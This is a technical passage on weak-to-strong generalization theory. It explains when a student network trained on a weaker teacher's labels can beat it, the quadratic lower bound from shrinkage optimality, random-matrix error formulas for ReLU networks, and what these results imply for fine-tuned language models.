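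For example, a teacher with 10,000 units in a problem with a million spare coordinates has an error of about 0.01. Its student, stopped at T ≈ 18, has an error of about 0.0001.

The factor K in the theorem is probably an artifact of the proof. According to the formula for the average teacher's shares, L_TE is close to 1/√M for any K much smaller than M, and the squared cosines that determine the student's remaining error are all close to 1 − 1/√M. This would give L_ST ≈ L_TE² without a factor K. The exponents of 2/3 don't seem essential either. The argument requires a small spare variance per teacher unit and a wide gap in variance between signal and spare coordinates, and the paper also has a general version for arbitrary variances.

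In this theorem both errors vanish as the networks grow, so it doesn't cover a teacher with a fixed error of, say, 20%. Medvedev and colleagues treat that case separately for problems with a fixed spare variance per unit, r, which include the worked example. They prove that L_ST ≤ 100·L_TE². This quadratic bound is below L_TE only if L_TE is below 0.01, so it doesn't prove a gain for any worse teacher. In the example, where L_TE = 0.20, the bound is 4, which is higher than the error from predicting zero everywhere.

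The constant is an artefact. In the same family, κ_1 tends to 1/(1 + r) as d grows, so the general bound, with T of order log M, tends to exactly L_TE². In the table above, the bound is already 0.0404 at M = 200, where L_TE² is 0.04.

### ReLU units: a gain that grows with the teacher

The ReLU theorem concerns targets that are the sum of a linear function and an even polynomial of degree at most ℓ. The teacher needs at least of order d^(2ℓ) units, and the student again stops at a time of order log M. With probability at least 1 − 3/M,

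L_ST ≤ C · [(log² M + log² L_TE)/√M] · L_TE,

where C depends on d and ℓ but not on M. As M grows the ratio L_ST/L_TE tends to 0 and the performance gap recovered tends to 1. Medvedev and colleagues published this result and the linear one in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

The dimension d is fixed here while M grows, which changes how the general bound works. Suppose the cutoff comes directly after the target's harmonics, at S = K. For a linear target and d = 32, the student learns quadratic harmonics 53 times more slowly than linear ones. After training for log M/λ_K, it has learned a fraction of up to about log M/53 of the teacher's quadratic part. That fraction grows slightly as the teacher improves, so with this cutoff the bound would leave the ratio L_ST/L_TE stuck at a small constant.

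The cutoff therefore has to rise as M grows, so that the student learns more and more slowly beyond it. Choosing S so that λ_{S+1} is about M^(−1/4) makes λ_{S+1}²T² of order log² M/√M, which is the rate in the theorem. This higher cutoff works because a larger teacher captures more harmonics well. In the rough formula above, 1 − κ_S is then at most of order M^(−3/4), which is smaller than the other contribution.

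The theorem is informative only for large networks. Even with C = 1, log² M/√M is 1.5 at M = 1,000 and drops below 1 only at about M = 5,500. The size condition is often stricter. For a quadratic target with d = 32, it requires about 32⁴ units, roughly a million, where log² M/√M is 0.19.

The factor log² L_TE comes from the stopping time. The student has to train until the signal it has not yet learned is small compared with the teacher's error, which takes time proportional to log(1/L_TE). The factor is harmless unless the teacher's error is as small as e^(−M^(1/4)), which would make the bound useless. Ruling this out requires a lower bound on the teacher's error, and the next result needs one too.

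### How the exponent 1.49 arises

By the ReLU theorem, the student's error is smaller than the teacher's by a factor of about √M. Writing this as L_ST ≈ L_TE^p requires knowing how fast L_TE shrinks as M grows. If L_TE fell like M^(−10), p would be only about 1.05, and the gain would hardly count as polynomial.

Medvedev and colleagues show that L_TE is at least of order M^(−a), where a is close to (d + 2)/(d − 2). Then 1/√M is at most of order L_TE^(1/(2a)), and up to logarithms

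L_ST ≤ C · L_TE^(1 + 1/(2a)).

For d = 200 this gives a = 202/198 ≈ 1.02 and an exponent of 1.49, and the exponent rises towards 1.5 as d grows. The paper states the result for d > 200 and describes this cut-off as arbitrary. At d = 32, the dimension in the simulations, a is 34/30 ≈ 1.13 and the exponent is about 1.44. At d = 10 the exponent would be 1.33.

The lower bound on L_TE is the step that relies on Gaussian universality, the assumption that replacing the features' coordinates with Gaussian numbers of the same variances leaves the errors unchanged. For Gaussian features, the average teacher loses a share ν/(λ_k + ν) of the target along e_k, where ν is set so that the shares it keeps, λ_k/(λ_k + ν), add up to M over all directions. If the eigenvalues fall roughly like k^(−a), about M of them lie above ν, so ν is of order M^(−a). For a fixed target, the teacher's error is of the same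 order.

For real ReLU features this is a conjecture. Nobody has proved it in this setting, though several groups have found good numerical agreement in others. The upper limit on the stopping time also depends on the conjecture, but the bound with log² L_TE does not.

An unconditional theorem shows that the student's advantage grows without limit as the teacher grows, and a conditional one gives a rate. That rate is probably not the best possible. Medvedev and colleagues expect their ReLU bound to be loose, and Oliveira and Paquette later obtained a quadratic relation for ReLU units, again by assuming universality.

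### Simulations

Medvedev and colleagues tested both models numerically. For ReLU units they used d = 32, a linear target, a student with 16,384 units and teachers with 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 units. They followed each student along its training path, recorded its lowest error, and fitted a power law to the pairs of errors:

L_ST = 1.18 · L_TE^1.85.

This curve gives a student error of 0.0018 for the 256-unit teacher, about one seventeenth of the teacher's error, which should be about 0.03. For a teacher with an error of 0.5, it gives a student error of 0.33.

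The fitted exponent is well above 1.44, as one would expect if the proof is loose. But I would not read too much into the second decimal, since no single power law can hold over the range of the five teacher sizes in the fit. A teacher with an error of 1 predicts zero everywhere, so its student also has an error of exactly 1, whereas the fitted curve gives 1.18.

The simulated teachers are also smaller than the accompanying theorem requires. Even if a linear target counts as degree 1, the condition M ≥ d^(2ℓ) calls for about 1,000 units. A milder condition in the appendix requires M/log M to be at least K, which is 33 here (the constant and 32 linear functions). With natural logarithms, M/log M is 46 for the teacher with 256 units and 26 for the one with 128, so only the largest teacher qualifies. The teachers with 16 and 32 units have too few units to span those 33 directions, and a 16-unit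 teacher captures on average at most half of a linear target. The students still beat their teachers, which is good evidence that the effect is more general than the theorem but rather weak evidence for the theorem's rate, which describes much larger teachers.

The linear simulations match their theorem's assumptions much better. They use K = 1, a target equal to the first coordinate, and d = M^(3/2), so the largest teacher, with 4,096 units, faces about 262,000 input coordinates. Teachers with 128 to 4,096 units give the fit

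L_ST = 1.12 · L_TE^2.03.

Over the range of errors expected for these teachers, about 0.08 to 0.015, the fitted curve stays within about 5% of L_TE², so the data don't distinguish an exponent of 2.03 from 2. At the best stopping time, the ratio L_ST/L_TE² approaches 1 as the teacher grows. The approximate formulas from the worked example account for this, giving a ratio of about 1.3 for 16 units and about 1.001 for 4,096. With 16 units, a spare coordinate has a variance of 1/16, and the student can't learn the signal without picking up some spill.

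In both models the gain disappears with overtraining. The ratio L_ST/L_TE falls below 1, reaches a minimum and climbs back towards 1 as the student converges to its teacher. The time before this happens depends on the size of the networks. In the linear theorem's setup, the student has relearned enough spill to double its error at about T = M^(3/4). The useful stopping times therefore run from about log M to about M^(3/4), which is 3 to 8 for a teacher with 16 units and 8 to 500 for one with 4,096. A large student of a large teacher can stop far from the best time and lose little of the gain.

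The student also has to be wide. The infinite-width bound assumes this, and Medvedev and colleagues examined it by varying the student's width. Width matters because the student's first layer is random too. When the student learns x_1 through M_ST random units, it adds a spill of its own, with about rM/M_ST times the energy of the signal learned, by the same calculation as for the teacher. In the worked example, where the teacher has 200 units and an error of 0.20, a student with 200 units would end up at about 0.23, worse than its teacher at any stopping time. A student with 2,000 units would reach about 0.065 and one with 20,000 about 0.043, against 0.040 for an infinitely wide student. In the ReLU simulations, the student is at least 64 times as wide as every teacher.

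## Why the student's error cannot fall far below the square of the teacher's

In both the linear and the ReLU model, the best student's error is roughly the square of its teacher's. Medvedev and colleagues prove that no student in this setup can do much better. For any features, width and stopping time, L_ST is at least ¾·L_TE². The proof relies only on the fact that scaling down the output of either the teacher or the student would not improve its fit to its own training labels.

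### Shrinkage optimality

Suppose a training method receives labels f_train and returns a predictor f. The predictor is shrinkage-optimal for these labels if multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1 never improves the fit:

‖f − f_train‖² ≤ ‖αf − f_train‖² for all 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

As a function of α, the right-hand side is a parabola with its lowest point at α = ⟨f, f_train⟩/‖f‖². Shrinking is useless exactly when this point lies at 1 or beyond, so the definition amounts to

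‖f‖² ≤ ⟨f, f_train⟩.

The teacher, as a projection of f∗, meets this condition with equality when f∗ provides the labels. The student's labels are the teacher's outputs, and by time T it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λ_k T) of each teacher coefficient a_k. This fraction lies between 0 and 1, so squaring it cannot make it larger:

‖f_student‖² = Σ_k (1 − e^(−λ_k T))² a_k² ≤ Σ_k (1 − e^(−λ_k T)) a_k² = ⟨f_student, f_teacher⟩.

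This bound holds at every stopping time, including T = ∞, and for a student of finite width, which has its own kernel and eigenfunctions.

Many other training methods also have this property. If a method picks the best fit from a convex class of functions that contains the zero function, the class also contains αf, so the method would have picked αf if it fitted better. The argument is similar for a method with a convex penalty that has its minimum at zero. Shrinking f cannot raise the penalty, so if αf fitted better, it would also have a lower penalised loss.

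### Two balls

Treat functions as points, with the root-mean-square difference as the distance between them. Completing the square in the condition above gives

‖f − f_train/2‖² ≤ ‖f_train‖²/4.

A shrinkage-optimal predictor lies in a ball whose diameter is the line segment from zero to its training labels. This segment ends at f∗ for the teacher and at f_teacher for the student.

The student's error is its squared distance from f∗. The nearest point of the student's ball lies on the line from f∗ to the ball's centre, so

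√L_ST ≥ ‖f∗ − f_teacher/2‖ − ‖f_teacher‖/2.

Let N = ‖f_teacher‖². Expanding L_TE = ‖f_teacher − f∗‖² gives ⟨f_teacher, f∗⟩ = (1 + N − L_TE)/2, and therefore

‖f∗ − f_teacher/2‖² = (1 + L_TE)/2 − N/4.

For a given L_TE, a teacher with more energy N allows a better student, since the distance to the centre falls and the radius grows. But the teacher's own shrinkage optimality requires N ≤ (1 + N − L_TE)/2, which means N ≤ 1 − L_TE. Substituting this largest value gives the theorem:

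L_ST ≥ F, where F = (√(1 + 3L_TE) − √(1 − L_TE))² / 4.

To compare F with the square of the teacher's error, multiply out the formula, which gives F(1 + L_TE − F) = L_TE². Now write g for the largest possible improvement, L_TE − F. The identity becomes a quadratic equation in L_TE,

L_TE² − (1 + g)L_TE + g(1 + g) = 0,

which has a real solution only if (1 + g)² ≥ 4g(1 + g), that is, if g ≤ 1/3. The factor 1 + L_TE − F therefore lies between 1 and 4/3, and F lies between ¾·L_TE² and L_TE². The constant ¾ is exact at L_TE = 2/3, where the floor is 1/3. For accurate teachers the floor is almost exactly the square.

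| Teacher's error L_TE | L_TE² | Floor F for the student's error | Largest removable share of the teacher's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.895 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.646 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.191 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 91% |

The last column is also the highest possible PGR if the student could reach zero error when trained on true labels. If the teacher has learned almost nothing and has an error of 0.99, the student's error cannot be below 0.895. Boosting algorithms can combine many predictors that are slightly better than chance into a good one, but they check each new predictor against true labels, which the student never sees.

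### A perfect feature is not enough

The limit holds whether the student's features are random, hand-picked or pretrained. For example, the one-unit teacher from earlier fits the target x_1 with x_1/2 + x_2/2 and has an error of 0.5. A student whose only feature is x_1 could represent the target exactly, but it learns x_1/2 from the teacher's labels. Its error is 0.25 because the labels contain only half of the signal.

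A student with a slightly worse feature does better. If its only feature is x_1 + 0.236·x_2, the best fit to the teacher is about 0.585·x_1 + 0.138·x_2, with an error of 0.191, which is exactly the floor. Tilting the feature towards the teacher's mistake lets the teacher's x_2 term raise the student's coefficient on x_1. So no proof that uses only shrinkage optimality can give a higher floor. The example also contradicts the claim in Medvedev and colleagues' conclusion that the student's error cannot be smaller than the square of the teacher's. That bound holds only up to the constant in their theorem.

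A random feature is unlikely to match one teacher's mistakes. When the target is a single eigenfunction of the student's kernel, as in the linear example, the student's coefficient on it never exceeds the teacher's coefficient, 1 − L_TE, so the lower bound of L_TE² on the student's error holds exactly.

Anyone who knows the target's mean square can easily restore the missing signal. In the linear example with 200 teacher units, multiplying the output of the student stopped at T = 10 by 1.25 gives it a mean square of 1, like the target's, and lowers its error from 0.040 to about 0.0006. The rescaled student is no longer shrinkage-optimal for the teacher's labels, so the theorem does not cover it. The floor therefore limits what certain training methods can learn from weak labels, but those labels can contain enough information to produce a much better student when the target's mean square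 is also known.

### Chains of students

One way around the limit might be to train a second student on the first student's outputs, a third on the second's, and so on. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because a student need not be shrinkage optimal even when its teacher is.

Consider again a teacher with an error of 0.5. As a vector, it has length 0.707 and makes an angle of 45° with the target. Let the first student's only feature point halfway between the teacher and the target, and let the second student's only feature be the target. Each projection multiplies the length by cos 22.5° ≈ 0.924, so the second student is 0.604·f∗, with an error of 0.157, which is below the single-student floor of 0.191. The multiple of f∗ that best fits the teacher's labels is 0.5·f∗, so shrinking the second student would improve its fit to the teacher, even though each student is shrinkage-optimal for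 the labels it was given.

The energy of the predictor can never grow along a chain. Shrinkage optimality gives ‖f‖² ≤ ⟨f, f_train⟩ ≤ ‖f‖·‖f_train‖, so ‖f‖ ≤ ‖f_train‖ at every step. The last student is then no longer than the teacher, whose length is at most √(1 − L_TE), while the target has length 1. The distance between them is at least the difference in length:

L_ST ≥ (1 − √(1 − L_TE))² ≥ ¼·L_TE².

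Medvedev and colleagues prove this for chains of any length, with arbitrary features and stopping times at each step. Chains can get arbitrarily close to the bound. With ten students whose features turn towards the target in steps of 4.5°, the error in the example falls to 0.099, and as the steps get smaller it approaches the limit of 0.086. For a teacher with an error of 0.9 the limit is 0.47, so even the best possible chain leaves a large error when the teacher is poor.

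Such a chain needs features chosen with the target in mind. Infinitely wide students with random features from the same distribution all have the same eigenfunctions, so two rounds of training multiply the teacher's coefficient on e_k by two factors between 0 and 1. The product is also between 0 and 1, so the second student is shrinkage-optimal for the teacher's labels and the single-student floor still applies to it.

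A second round can still help because it sharpens the cutoff between fast and slow directions. With ReLU units and d = 32, a student that has learned 99% of the teacher's linear part has also learned about 8% of its quadratic part. After a second round of the same length, these shares fall to 98% and 0.7%.

### Starting somewhere other than zero

The proof for gradient flow needs the output weights to start at zero. If the student starts from a function with coefficients c_k, its coefficient at time T is

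(1 − e^(−λ_k T)) a_k + e^(−λ_k T) c_k.

In slow directions the student keeps whatever it started with, and if that is good, the student can be arbitrarily better than its teacher.

For example, suppose the target is (e_1 + e_2)/√2, and the student learns e_1 at rate 1 and e_2 at rate 0.005. The teacher has one unit, which computes e_1, so it fits e_1/√2 and has an error of 0.5. The student starts at e_2/√2 after pretraining, also with an error of 0.5. After training on the teacher's labels until T = 10, the student has learned e_1 almost completely and kept 95% of its original e_2. Its error is about 0.001, compared with a floor of 0.191 for a student that starts at zero. This is weak-to-strong generalization from complementary knowledge, since each model began with the component the other lacked.

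But a student can beat the limit without gaining anything from weak labels. If the student had started at 0.9·f∗, with an error of 0.01, training would have pulled it towards the teacher and increased its error.

Medvedev and colleagues list two other exceptions of the same kind. A penalty on the distance from a pretrained model, rather than from zero, keeps the student near the pretrained solution. A class of functions that does not contain zero can also have part of the answer built in. For instance, a student that can only choose b in x_1 + b·x_3 returns exactly x_1 when fitted to x_1/2 + x_2/2. In the theory of Charikar and colleagues, the student's class is too restricted to reproduce the teacher, and the limit applies only if the classes contain zero.

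### Teachers that fit noise

The theorem also assumes that the teacher is shrinkage-optimal for the true target. A teacher trained on a limited number of noisy labels may not be. If it outputs f∗ plus unrelated noise with energy 0.5, its error is 0.5, but multiplying its output by 2/3 would lower the error to 0.33. A student that filtered out the noise would have no error.

The closest thing to a published counterexample has a teacher of this kind. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fit the teacher to a finite number of noisy labels with a ridge penalty, and the student to the teacher's labels on fresh inputs. In some regimes the student's error falls at the best rate any method could achieve with the teacher's data, while the teacher's error does not fall. With kernel eigenvalues that decay like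 k^(−2) and a moderately smooth target, their formula implies that using a thousand times as many labelled examples cuts the student's error by a factor of 100. This would be impossible under the quadratic floor, where the student's error can vanish only if the teacher's does.

The two results are compatible because a teacher whose error comes mostly from fitted noise would benefit from shrinking. Wu and colleagues' rates are also for a formula for the student's error, not the error itself. They expect the formula to match the true error widely, but have proved this for only some of these regimes.

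They also find that a student cannot improve the rate of an optimally tuned teacher. If labelled examples are scarce, a student can therefore improve on a well-tuned teacher by at most a constant factor. The quadratic gains of Medvedev and colleagues come from a teacher that has unlimited labels and too few units.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, put no condition on how the teacher's errors arise. If the student projects the labels onto its own feature space and that space contains the target, the student's error is the part of the teacher's error inside the space. A teacher could therefore have a large error entirely outside the space and its student would have none. They also point out that weak labels can partly cancel a student's own shrinkage. This requires a teacher that overshoots the target, whereas a least-squares teacher undershoots it and makes the student's shrinkage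 worse.

### What the limit implies for fine-tuned language models

Burns and colleagues came closest to the theorem's setting when they trained only a linear layer on the strong model's fixed representations. The limit would apply to such a student, however good its representations, if it were trained from zero with squared loss on plentiful weak labels and the teacher were also shrinkage-optimal. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and changes all its layers. Li and Cai note that a nonzero start adds an offset to an otherwise linear learning rule, and that nonlinear fine-tuning breaks the linearity altogether.

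Neither change necessarily lifts the limit. For any network whose output is a weighted sum of last-layer features, gradient flow on the squared loss changes the sum of the squared output weights at a rate proportional to

⟨f, f_train⟩ − ‖f‖².

The network is therefore shrinkage-optimal for its labels exactly when this sum is not falling, even if the lower layers are learning new features. An output layer that starts at zero has to grow at first, so the limit applies for at least the early part of training. A pretrained output layer may shrink, and then the limit does not apply. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove gains for a convolutional student that learns its own features, but the ball argument covers such students only while the sum is not falling.

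I think the measure of success matters more. Language-model experiments mostly measure classification accuracy, and shrinking a predictor towards zero does not change which class it picks. Suppose a linear teacher with 200 units faces 160,000 spare coordinates of variance 0.005. Its error is 0.8, and it gets the sign of x_1 right on only about 65% of inputs. A student stopped at T = 5 still has a squared error of 0.64, because it has learned only a fifth of the signal. But it has removed nearly all of the spill, so it gets the sign right on about 98% of inputs. Measured by accuracy, this weak teacher produces an excellent student, even in the model where the quadratic limit holds. Oliveira and Paquette mention related work by David Wu and Anant Sahai on a transition from random guessing to perfect generalization in classification.

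The ball argument also relies on squared loss, whereas language models usually train with cross-entropy, which compares predicted probabilities with labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that under cross-entropy a student gains from making more confident predictions. The theorem's student moves in the opposite direction, because shrinking a classifier's outputs towards zero makes its predictions less confident.

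*Trust Functions* (2026) notes in its review of the field that weakly supervised language models still trail models trained on true labels. It attributes the gap to systematic teacher mistakes that students inherit and to task-relevant directions that the weak labels don't cover. The quadratic limit is unlikely to explain the gap, since it concerns the size of the student's outputs and the experiments mostly measure accuracy. *Trust Functions* proposes training only on weak labels that a learned filter judges to be correct. The theorem wouldn't cover this method either, because the student would be shrinkage-optimal only on the selected inputs.

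## Error formulas from random matrix theory

Medvedev and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the student's error but don't calculate its value. Oliveira and Paquette use random matrix theory to calculate the errors of both networks at every stopping time. Their formulas are deterministic equivalents, nonrandom expressions that the errors of a large random network should approach regardless of which first layer is drawn.

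### The point where the teacher runs out of units

Oliveira and Paquette place the eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2, … on the diagonal of a matrix Ψ and define a number ν by

tr[Ψ(Ψ + νI)^(−1)] = M.

The trace adds up the diagonal entries, so the condition reads

s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + … = M, where s_k = λ_k/(λ_k + ν).

As in the linear example, the average teacher keeps a share s_k of the target's component along eigenfunction e_k. This share is close to 1 if λ_k is far above ν, one half if the two are equal, and close to 0 if λ_k is far below ν. The shares fall as ν rises, so exactly one value of ν makes them add up to M, provided more than M eigenvalues are non-zero. This value is the teacher's capacity edge, the eigenvalue at which its units are used up.

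Oliveira and Paquette also describe ν as the level above which about M eigenvalues lie. This is fair when the eigenvalues decline smoothly, but it can be badly off when they have large gaps. In the linear example, only one eigenvalue lies above ν, and the teacher spreads its other 199 units thinly over the spare directions.

ReLU networks behave similarly. The table gives the formula's results for a teacher with M = 28³ = 21,952 units in dimension d = 28, where ν is about 1.3 × 10^(−8).

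| Degree | Independent harmonics | Eigenvalue divided by ν | Share kept | Units used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 450,000 | nearly 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 28 | 25,000 | nearly 100% | 28 |
| 2 | 405 | 540 | 99.8% | 404 |
| 4 | 31,059 | 0.56 | 36% | 11,140 |
| 6 | 1,076,103 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 4,950 |
| 8 and above | unlimited | below 0.0001 | below 0.01% | 5,420 |

The edge lies within the harmonics of degree 4. The teacher uses 2% of its units to capture quadratic functions almost perfectly, and the other 98% on functions that it captures partially or hardly at all.

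Let b_k be the target's coefficient on e_k, so that the b_k² add up to 1. The formula for the teacher's error is

L_TE = Σ_k b_k² · ν/(λ_k + ν) = Σ_k b_k² (1 − s_k).

Each direction's contribution to the teacher's error is the target's energy in that direction times the share that the teacher misses. With the numbers in the table, the teacher's error is about 0.0019 for a quadratic harmonic and about 0.64 for a harmonic of degree 4. The error of ridge regression with penalty ν has the same form, although the teacher was trained without a penalty on its weights.

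### The student's error in two parts

Let q_k = e^(−λ_k t) again be the fraction of the teacher's coefficient on e_k that the student has not yet learned at time t. Oliveira and Paquette's formula for the student's error is a sum, L_ST(t) = B(t) + V(t), and in terms of s_k and q_k its two parts are

B(t) = Σ_k b_k² (1 − (1 − q_k) s_k)²,

V(t) = h(t) · Σ_k b_k² s_k(1 − s_k), where h(t) = Σ_k s_k(1 − s_k)(1 − q_k)² / Σ_k s_k(1 − s_k).

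B(t) is the squared bias, the error of the average student, where the average is over random draws of the teacher. The average teacher's labels contain a share s_k of the signal along e_k, and the student has learned a fraction 1 − q_k of that, so the average student lacks a share 1 − (1 − q_k)s_k. As training continues, q_k falls to 0 and the missing share shrinks to 1 − s_k. It cannot shrink further because the labels do not contain the rest of the signal.

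V(t) is the variance, which measures how much individual students differ from the average student. The sum of b_k² s_k(1 − s_k) over k is the energy of the spill, the random part of the teacher, and h(t) is the fraction of that energy the student has copied. This fraction rises from 0 to 1 as the student learns more directions.

The weights s_k(1 − s_k) determine how the spill spreads over the eigenfunctions. They are largest for eigenvalues near ν, because randomness has little effect in directions that the teacher captures fully or not at all. In the d = 28 example, harmonics of degree 4 carry about 41% of the spill and higher degrees carry nearly all of the rest. Quadratic harmonics carry only 0.004%, so a student can learn a quadratic target from this teacher while picking up very little of the spill.

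At t = 0 every q_k is 1, so the variance is 0 and the bias is Σ b_k² = 1, the error from predicting zero. At t = ∞ every q_k is 0 and h = 1, so the bias is Σ b_k²(1 − s_k)² and the variance is Σ b_k² s_k(1 − s_k). These add up to L_TE, as they should, because (1 − s_k)² + s_k(1 − s_k) = 1 − s_k.

For the linear example with 200 teacher units and 10,000 spare coordinates, the formulas give these values:

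| Stopping time | Squared bias | Variance | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2427 | 0.0001 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0.0390 | 0.0005 | 0.0395 |
| 100 | 0.0390 | 0.0246 | 0.0636 |
| 1,000 | 0.0390 | 0.156 | 0.195 |
| ∞ | 0.0390 | 0.158 | 0.197 |

The errors are slightly lower than those in the earlier table for this example, which used cruder approximations. By T = 10, the bias has reached its minimum and the variance has barely started to grow.

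The error is lowest where the bias falls exactly as fast as the variance rises, which in this example happens at about T = 8, with an error of 0.039. Oliveira and Paquette place the best stopping time where the bias and variance are equal, but that is only a loose guide. Here the two do not become equal until about T = 137, by which time the error has doubled.

### How the formulas arise

Let P_0 be the projection onto the functions orthogonal to every teacher unit. The teacher's error is the squared norm of the target's projection under P_0, L_TE = ⟨f∗, P_0 f∗⟩. This error depends on the random first layer, and the aim is to replace it with a deterministic quantity.

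Each unit can be written as the vector of its coefficients on the eigenfunctions. Let H be the average, over the M units, of the outer product of this vector with itself. H sends a function to zero exactly when the function is orthogonal to all the units, and P_0 is the projection onto these functions. The resolvent R(z) = (H − zI)^(−1) therefore behaves like −P_0/z as z approaches 0, so a good approximation of the resolvent also gives one for P_0.

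If the coefficients are Gaussian, the approximation can be derived by integration by parts. Stein's lemma states that E[z f(z)] = E[f′(z)] for a standard Gaussian z. Oliveira and Paquette apply it to the identity R(z)(H − zI) = I. After some rearrangement, this turns averages of products of R and H into averages of R alone, plus terms that vanish for large networks. Dropping those terms leaves a matrix Dyson equation, which determines the approximate resolvent up to one unknown number. The condition for ν fixes that number near z = 0. The approximation to P_0 is then ν(Ψ + νI)^(−1), a diagonal matrix whose entries are the missed shares 1 − s_k, and the teacher formula follows.

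The student's error is harder to compute because it contains the product P_0SP_0, where S = (I − e^(−Ψt))² measures how much the student has learned. The random projection P_0 appears twice, so multiplying two averages would miss its fluctuations. Oliveira and Paquette add εS to H and differentiate the resolvent R at ε = 0, which gives the two-resolvent product −RSR. Changing ε affects the approximate resolvent directly and also through the unknown number that plays the role of ν. The direct effect becomes part of the bias, and the indirect effect is the variance.

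### The square as a floor

The formulas give a short proof that the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's:

L_ST(t) ≥ B(t) ≥ Σ_k b_k² (1 − s_k)²

≥ (Σ_k b_k² (1 − s_k))² = L_TE².

The first line drops the variance, which is never negative, and sets every q_k to 0. The second line uses the fact that a weighted average of squares, with the b_k² as weights, is at least the square of the weighted average. The proof works for any stopping time, activation and target for which the formulas are defined.

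The constant here is 1, whereas the general theorem of Medvedev and colleagues has ¾. For a teacher with an error of 0.5, the formulas give a floor of 0.25 and the theorem gives 0.191. The results are compatible because they cover different students. A student reaches 0.191 if its feature tilts towards its teacher's mistake. The formulas describe a typical teacher and a student whose kernel does not depend on the draw, so the teacher's random mistakes cancel in the average student and only add to the error as variance. An individual teacher could still have a student slightly below L_TE² if the target combines several eigenfunctions and the spill happens to be in a direction that helps the student.

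Equality in the second line requires the teacher to miss the same fraction of the target's component in every direction where that component is nonzero. This always holds for a target of a single harmonic degree, since all harmonics of one degree have the same eigenvalue.

### Quadratic gains for ReLU networks

The main theorem of Oliveira and Paquette covers ReLU units on the sphere and a target of a single degree ℓ0, which must be 1 or an even number. The teacher has M = d^α units, and d grows while α and ℓ0 stay fixed. If the student stops at

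T = (log M + log(1/L_TE)) / σ_ℓ0²,

where σ_ℓ0² is the eigenvalue of the target's degree, and if α is greater than ℓ0, then the formulas give

L_TE of order d^(−(α − ℓ0)) and L_ST(T) of order L_TE².

For a quadratic target and a teacher with d³ units, the teacher's error therefore falls like 1/d and the student's like 1/d². If α is at most ℓ0, the teacher has too few units to learn the target, and both errors stay of order 1.

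The exponents come from the size of ν. The eigenvalues of a ReLU network sum to 1/(2d), and every fixed degree that the network can express holds a constant fraction of this total. Directions beyond the edge have shares of about λ_k/ν, which sum to order 1/(dν). These shares account for a constant fraction of the teacher's d^α units, so ν is of order d^(−α−1). The target's eigenvalue is of order d^(−ℓ0−1), and L_TE is roughly ν divided by this eigenvalue, or d^(−(α − ℓ0)).

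For M = d³ and a quadratic target, the same reasoning also gives the constant. The eigenvalues above degree 2 add up to about (π − 3)/(4πd). Dividing this sum by M gives ν. Dividing ν by the quadratic eigenvalue, which is about 1/(2πd³), gives L_TE ≈ (π − 3)/(2d) ≈ 0.071/d. Oliveira and Paquette list this constant without proof.

By the stopping time T, the student has learned all but a fraction L_TE/M of the teacher's signal, so the squared bias is almost exactly L_TE². The variance is L_TE(1 − L_TE) times h(T), the fraction of the spill that the student has copied. The student has copied all of the spill up to degree ℓ0, but the teacher captures those directions so well that they contain almost none of it. Most of the spill lies beyond degree ℓ0, where the student has had little time to learn. So h(T) is of order L_TE² and the variance is of order L_TE³, both up to a factor of log² d. The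 variance therefore becomes negligible next to the squared bias as d grows.

### Which degrees an activation can learn

The ReLU rules out odd degrees above 1, and other activations rule out different ones. To find out which, scale the inputs so that each unit computes σ(√d⟨u, x⟩). In high dimension, √d⟨u, x⟩ is close to a standard Gaussian z, and the relevant quantities are the activation's Hermite coefficients

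c_ℓ = E[σ(z) He_ℓ(z)] / √(ℓ!),

where He_ℓ is the Hermite polynomial of degree ℓ. Hermite polynomials are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution, and here they take over the role of the harmonics. The eigenvalues of degree ℓ add up to about c_ℓ², so the network sees degree ℓ in high dimension if c_ℓ is not zero.

| Activation | Degrees with a non-zero coefficient |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0, 1 and all even degrees |
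| tanh | all odd degrees |
| Logistic sigmoid | 0 and all odd degrees |
| Logistic sigmoid with a typical bias | all degrees |

The sigmoid without a bias misses the even degrees because it is an odd function plus a constant. Shifting its input by a fixed number b breaks this symmetry, and the shifted sigmoid includes every degree for all but countably many values of b.

Oliveira and Paquette prove the same quadratic relation, with the same exponents as for ReLU, for a target degree at which the activation has a non-zero coefficient. The activation must also have a non-zero coefficient at some degree above α, which is true of every non-polynomial activation. The proof needs only the order of magnitude of a few eigenvalues and a bound on their sum. It is short enough to check by hand, which is useful because, according to the paper, language models generated some of its proofs, including the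 appendix that contains this one.

Weak-to-strong training achieves nothing if the activation has no component of the target's degree. For example, a tanh network's features are all orthogonal to a quadratic target, so the teacher's best fit is zero. The student starts at zero and stays there, so both errors remain at 1.

A polynomial activation of degree p has the opposite problem. Its features span only about d^p dimensions, so a teacher with many more units than that can express every function in the span exactly, which leaves the student no errors to correct.

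### Growing dimension and growing width

The exponent of 1.49 that Medvedev and colleagues derived for ReLU and the quadratic result describe different limits. Medvedev and colleagues fix the input dimension at a value above 200 and let the teacher's size go to infinity, while Oliveira and Paquette let the dimension grow and tie the teacher's size to it. Neither theorem therefore implies the other, even though 1.49 is less than 2.

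It is still possible to compare the methods on common ground, and Oliveira and Paquette do this by putting M = d^α into the general ReLU bound from the earlier paper. With the student stopped soon after it has learned the target's degree, that bound guarantees a gain only if α is greater than 2ℓ0, while the formulas predict one for every α above ℓ0. Quadratic targets illustrate the difference:

| Teacher's units M | Exponent p in L_ST ≈ L_TE^p from the earlier bound | Exponent from the formulas |
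|---|---|---|
| d³ | no gain proved | 2 |
| d⁵ | 4/3 | 2 |
| d⁸ | 5/3 | 2 |
| d^α with very large α | close to 3/2 | 2 |

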